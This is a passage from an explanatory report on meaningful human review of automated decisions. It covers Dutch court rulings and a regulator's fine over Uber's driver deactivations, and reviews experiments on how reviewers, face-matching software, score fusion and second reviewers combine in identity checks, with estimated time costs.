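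A lower court had accepted this kind of explanation in March 2021, in one of the Dutch platform cases that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) discuss. The law firm De Clercq reports that Uber described an investigation by specialists and a rule that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. The court considered that meaningful human involvement.

The appeal court wanted to know what people had done in these drivers' cases. For three of the four, BDK Advokati reports, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Nobody disputed that the fourth driver had attended an interview before losing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the court's view that Uber had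 not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The same summary then gives the outcome as meaningful human intervention in every case, which conflicts with its own account of the reasoning. The EU agency Eurofound also reports that the court found the reviews symbolic.

The drivers succeeded without having to prove automation bias, because the company could describe its procedure but could not show that anyone had followed it in a meaningful way. If a court applied this reasoning to a refused applicant, an identity service that kept only names and approvals could be in the same position. The two-person rule would not help much, since two people who see the same fraud signal can both defer to it. An interview is better evidence of human involvement, though it does not show that the interviewer judged the case well.

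*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on this and two related judgments, describes the test in European guidelines, which requires more than symbolic intervention by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš objects that the court limited the right to an explanation of the algorithm to fully automated decisions, so people lose that right when a human formally decides, even if the software played a crucial part. The limit also gives companies a reason to make nominal reviews look real, because a convincing record of human involvement could spare them from explaining their software.

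In a later, separate and much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

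Uber said it would appeal and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. By the company's count, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. With so few cases, Uber could support its claim by naming the person who decided each one and producing a record of what that person examined.

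## Which review designs make the decision more accurate

A service can use good records to establish that a person examined a case, but it also needs to know whether that person made the decision more accurate. In the face-matching experiments described earlier, people who saw an accurate system's answer usually did worse than the system alone. Researchers have tried to improve these results by changing when people see the answer, choosing people who use it well, and mathematically combining human and software judgements.

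### Changing when and how the answer appears

A reviewer who sees the word "match" beside two faces may look at them less carefully. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delaying the system's answer helps. A companion paper, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), tested other changes to what people see. Each paper reports three preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data. The participants were students and online volunteers, almost all living in Germany, who compared cropped greyscale photographs of men. The answers came from a real face-matching system that was right on about 92.5 percent of the pairs.

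| What the researchers changed | Participants | Pairs each | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on request, or always shown | 80 | 160 | No significant difference |
| Similarity rating on request, or always shown | 77 | 160 | No significant difference |
| Answer only after a disagreement, or always shown | 86 | 120 | 93.2% against 92.3%, not significant |
| Stated system accuracy of 95%, 70% or no figure | 94 | 192 | No significant difference between the three |
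| Impostors in 50%, 10% or 5% of pairs | 78 | 120 | No significant difference |
| Similarity rating added to "match" or "mismatch" | 75 | 160 | 1.1 points higher with the rating |

Participants who could request the system's answer did so on 27 percent of pairs. They followed it more often when they requested it than when it appeared automatically. When they did not request it, they did better on the pairs the system got wrong and worse on those it got right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of seeing the answer.

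The disagreement experiment is closer to how a hybrid check might work. Participants first judged each pair alone, then saw the system's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could change their minds. The following results, calculated from the published error shares, are for every 1,000 pairs, of which the system got 75 wrong.

| Outcome per 1,000 pairs | Answer always shown | Answer only after a disagreement |
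|---|---|---|
| System errors that participants corrected | 54 | 47 |
| System errors that remained | 21 | 28 |
| Correct answers that participants overturned | 56 | 40 |

Judging first made the final decisions slightly more accurate because participants overturned fewer of the system's correct answers. It did not help them catch more of its errors. On 19 of the 75 pairs, their first answer matched the system's wrong answer, so no disagreement prompted a second look. When they disagreed with a wrong answer, they kept their own 84 percent of the time. An identity service that escalates only disagreements would likewise miss any impostor whom both the software and the reviewer accept.

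Participants who judged first scored slightly above the system's 92.5 percent, which is unusual in these studies. They corrected 62 percent of its errors and overturned 4.3 percent of its correct answers, so the first rate was about 14 times the second. By the formula given earlier, it must be more than 12.3 times the second for reviewers to improve on software that is right 92.5 percent of the time. If the software were right 99 percent of the time and both rates stayed the same, participants would lower its accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

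Showing participants a figure for the system's accuracy did not help them either. The figures were fictitious, and the system's true accuracy stayed the same. Participants were most accurate on average when they saw no figure, although the differences could be due to chance. A manager therefore has little reason to put a supplier's accuracy claim on the reviewer's screen.

The result on rare impostors differs from Papesh and Goldinger's earlier finding that people miss impostors more often when they are rare. Kokje and colleagues point out that the earlier study told participants when they had made a mistake, while theirs did not. Their participants did lean further towards "match" when impostors were rare. The rarest condition also contained only two impostor pairs, so a real decline in detection could easily have gone unnoticed.

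### Choosing people who use the answer well

Some people use a system's advice much better than others. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 Americans to judge 40 pairs of faces without help and another 40 with advice from a simulated system. The researchers correctly told them that the system was right 95 percent of the time. With the system's advice, average accuracy rose from 82 to 91 percent.

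Before seeing any advice, 130 participants said they trusted the system to help them and 30 said they did not. Accuracy rose by a median of 10 points among those who trusted it and 6.25 points among the others. Participants also improved more if they rated their trust in the system higher than their confidence in themselves, although the correlation was moderate (0.32).

Trust helped because most mistakes came from disagreeing with the system when it was right. Participants who received the system's advice made about 3.5 mistakes in 40 pairs. They accepted an average of 0.9 of the system's two errors, so they must have overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers. Someone who followed the system more often would avoid some of those 2.6 mistakes and could add at most 1.1 by accepting errors they would otherwise have caught.

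Trusting the system can become a disadvantage when it starts to fail. On the two pairs it got wrong, participants who trusted it were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who did not. Without advice, both groups had scored about 78 percent on such pairs. If a new attack fooled the software 100 times and these rates applied, trusting reviewers would miss 47 of the impostors and distrustful ones 33. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it covers only two pairs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

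Fifteen participants, or 9 percent, scored 100 percent with advice. They must have corrected both of the system's errors and accepted all 38 of its correct answers. Another 22 scored 97.5 percent, and 37 matched the system's 95 percent. These 74 people had averaged 86 percent when working alone, compared with 79 percent for everyone else. Participants who scored higher with advice also tended to trust the system more.

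A service could look for such people when it hires, but one short test would not identify them reliably. Participants had only two system errors to catch, so some of the 15 may have been lucky. A second test with new faces would show how many could repeat the result. People with the same score may also have worked differently. Of the 37 who scored exactly 95 percent, eight agreed with the system on every pair, while another eight corrected both of its errors but overturned two correct answers. Asking candidates how good they are would not help, because participants' confidence in their own ability did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

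Super-recognisers, who are naturally gifted at recognising faces, also make different kinds of mistake from trained examiners. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 37 super-recognisers with forensic examiners on a difficult professional test. The two groups were similarly accurate. The super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently but tended to answer "same person", while the examiners worked slowly and did not have this bias. A bank might hire super-recognisers for their speed, but it would need to check how many impostors they accept.

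### Combining separate judgements

A service could collect the reviewer's and the software's judgements separately and average them, instead of showing the reviewer the software's answer. Researchers call this fusion. The reviewer rates how likely the faces are to match, and the software produces a similarity score.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested fusion with 184 people and 20 very difficult pairs of photographs. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

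The median AUC was 0.93 for forensic facial examiners, 0.87 for facial reviewers, who are trained to work faster, and 0.68 for students. The best of four algorithms scored 0.96. Averaging each examiner's ratings with that algorithm's scores raised the examiners' median to a perfect 1, which was better than averaging the ratings of two examiners. Averaging an examiner's ratings with the scores of the weakest algorithm, which had an AUC of 0.68, brought no improvement.

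The facial reviewers probably resemble an identity service's staff most closely. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) gives checking visa applications as an example of their work. Fusion helped them too, but the professionals had three months to complete the test, so the results do not show how accurate they would be in 30 seconds.

The calculation first has to put the two scores on the same scale. Suppose the reviewer's ratings run from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), and the software's scores (*s*) run from 0.10 to 0.90. The formula that Phillips and others have used for rescaling then becomes:

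Rescaled score = (*s* − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) × 6 − 3

In this invented example, a result above zero means "same person".

| Pair | Software's score | Rescaled | Reviewer's rating | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, different people | 0.58 | +0.6 | −2 | −0.7 | Correct |
| B, same person | 0.82 | +2.4 | −1 | +0.7 | Correct |
| C, different people | 0.66 | +1.2 | +1 | +1.1 | Wrong |
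| D, same person | 0.54 | +0.3 | −2 | −0.85 | Wrong |

The software alone would have accepted the impostor in pair A, but averaging led to a rejection because the reviewer was fairly sure that the faces differed and the software's result only weakly indicated a match. In pair B, the software's result corrected the reviewer's mistake. Averaging could not help with pair C because the reviewer and the software were both wrong. In pair D, the reviewer's confident wrong answer outweighed the software's correct one.

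The gain therefore depends on the two making different errors. Let *d*₁ be the sensitivity (*d′*) of the better judge and *d*₂ that of the weaker one, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. If both sets of scores contain the same amount of random error, then:

Sensitivity of the average = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) ÷ √(2 + 2*r*)

This is higher than *d*₁ only if *d*₂ ÷ *d*₁ is greater than √(2 + 2*r*) − 1. If the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), the weaker judge needs more than about 41 percent of the better one's sensitivity to help. If the errors are identical (*r* = 1), a weaker judge cannot help.

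People and software seem to differ enough for fusion to work. Mueller and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the faces in each pair looked. The ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.54 for same-person pairs and 0.43 for different-person pairs. If a reviewer's errors correlated with the software's to the same degree, the reviewer would need about 70 percent of the software's sensitivity for fusion to improve the result.

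Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) later looked for this limit in real data in *Unlocking the power of partnership*. They reused the 2018 results and those of an older test with 84 pairs, in which participants had up to 30 seconds for each pair. The closer a person's accuracy was to the software's, the more averaging helped. The researchers then compared two methods. The first averaged everyone with the software. The second averaged only the people whose AUC was close enough to the software's, and used the software alone in place of the rest.

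| Average AUC | 84-pair test, 73 people | 20-pair test, 184 people |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the software | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people close enough to the software | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest gap that still counted as close | 0.092 | 0.188 |

People who are clearly less accurate than the software can therefore still improve its decisions, but averaging everyone's judgments with the software's is risky. Doing so lowered average accuracy on the 20-pair test and, on the other test, left a quarter of the human–software pairs less accurate than the software alone. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same data they used to measure the gain, so a service applying it to new reviewers should expect a smaller improvement.

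The more accurate the software is, the more accurate reviewers must be for averaging their judgments with its scores to help. Software that exactly meets NIST's limits for false matches and false non-matches has a *d′* of about 6. For a simple average to be more accurate than that software alone, a reviewer would need a *d′* of at least 2.5 on the same faces, even if the reviewer's errors were unrelated to the software's. Carragher and Hancock's participants averaged 1.67 when working alone, although on harder photographs than those the limits assume. A service could give weaker reviewers less weight in the average, but it would first have to measure each reviewer's accuracy, for example with seeded test cases.

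Confident reviewers can have too much influence on an average rating. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. A mistaken +3 moves the average much more than a mistaken +1, so a service may need to adjust for how each person uses the scale.

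Fusion also takes the final decision away from the reviewer. This conflicts with the French industry rules, which make a human operator responsible for the verdict.

### Adding a second reviewer

Adding a second person can improve accuracy, as adding software can, if the two people judge separately. In the 20-pair test, individuals averaged an AUC of 0.80 and randomly chosen pairs of people averaged 0.87, both well below the software's 0.96. In the 84-pair test, random pairs of people scored 0.946, almost matching that test's software.

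Phillips and colleagues also searched for the best way to pair people, which raised the averages to 0.96 and 0.97, about as good as the software or better. But they used the test results to choose the pairs, so some of the advantage may not carry over to new cases. A service would have to pair its staff using one set of cases and then test the pairs on another.

The second reviewer needs to work independently, because a colleague's verdict can sway people as much as the software's. Discussion isn't necessarily harmful, since the 2025 paper cites studies in which it produced gains similar to those from averaging separate judgments. But in those studies two people worked on the decision together, while a second reviewer who only sees a colleague's "approve" gets the verdict without any discussion.

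For faces, pairing a reviewer with good software usually produces more accurate decisions than pairing two reviewers. Documents could be different, because the software is much weaker there. None of these studies tested pairs of reviewers on forged documents.

### Training, explanations and confidence displays

Carragher and colleagues describe face matching as rather resistant to training, though some evidence conflicts with this. Forensic examiners perform well after extensive training, but talent, motivation or the time they take could also explain their results. In the 2018 study, every group of specialists included at least one person who scored below the median student, so a certificate cannot replace testing each reviewer.

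Practice with the software can make people worse at catching its errors. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants first saw only correct answers from the software and were told after each decision whether they had been right. They came to rely on the software more, and made more mistakes when it later gave wrong answers. Training should therefore include cases in which the software is wrong.

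Explanations might help reviewers judge whether to trust a particular answer from the software. One kind, the saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the software. According to Kokje and colleagues, a 2022 study of synthetic faces by Boyd and others found that people improved when they saw the software's decision but not when they saw saliency maps. Explanations have had mixed results in other fields too. Sometimes they made people more likely to accept wrong advice, because seeing an explanation increased their trust.

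A similarity rating is simpler, and it could warn reviewers that a case is close to the threshold. In the experiment that added ratings to the software's answers, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but only because participants followed correct answers more often. When the answer was wrong, they did slightly worse with the rating, although that difference could be due to chance. They also became more certain of their decisions.

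Making people request the rating did not solve the problem. They requested it for 20 percent of the pairs the system got wrong and 12 percent of those it got right, which suggests they had some sense of when to be suspicious. But people who requested it then followed the system less, whether it was right or wrong, and became less accurate on the pairs it got right.

The rating may work better without the word "match" beside it. Mueller and colleagues' participants saw only the rating and were more cautious about borderline pairs. In the newer experiment, participants saw the rating alongside the answer and seem to have treated it as extra support for that answer.

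A service can also use the score without displaying it. Kokje and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers in their set had ratings close to the threshold, and they suggest sending only uncertain cases to people. This would save reviewers' time, but it would not stop an attack that gets a high score, such as a forged licence carrying the impostor's own photograph.

### What the designs cost in time

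None of these experiments took place in a working identity service. The 2018 study came closest because it included people who compare faces for a living. But according to Neuroscience News' *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners*, the study did not test fusion under the conditions of forensic casework, where examiners were not then combining their judgements with software.

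The times below are estimates based on the 5 or 6 seconds that people typically take to compare two faces and ID.me's average of 80 seconds to review a document.

| Design | Added time per case | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on request | A key press in about a quarter of cases | Online volunteers |
| Answer only after a disagreement | Just under 1 second on average, for a second look at 15% of pairs | Online volunteers |
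| Selecting reviewers by test | None, but about 16 minutes for each candidate | Online volunteers |
| Averaging with software | Little if a reviewer already compares the faces, otherwise 5–6 seconds | Students and professionals, outside their usual work |
| Second independent reviewer | 5–6 seconds for faces, 80 seconds for a document | Students and professionals, on faces only |
| Training | None, unless it teaches a slower method | Trained examiners, compared with other groups |
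| Similarity rating | The time to read one number | Online volunteers |
| Saliency map | The time to study another image | Participants judging synthetic faces |

For 100,000 applicants, a second look after each disagreement would take roughly 24 hours of reviewers' time if people disagreed with the software as often as in the experiment. Having a second person compare every pair of faces would take about 150 hours, and having a second person examine every document would take about 2,200 hours. Limiting the second document review to the 1,099 cases in the earlier example's fallback queue would reduce that to about 24 hours.
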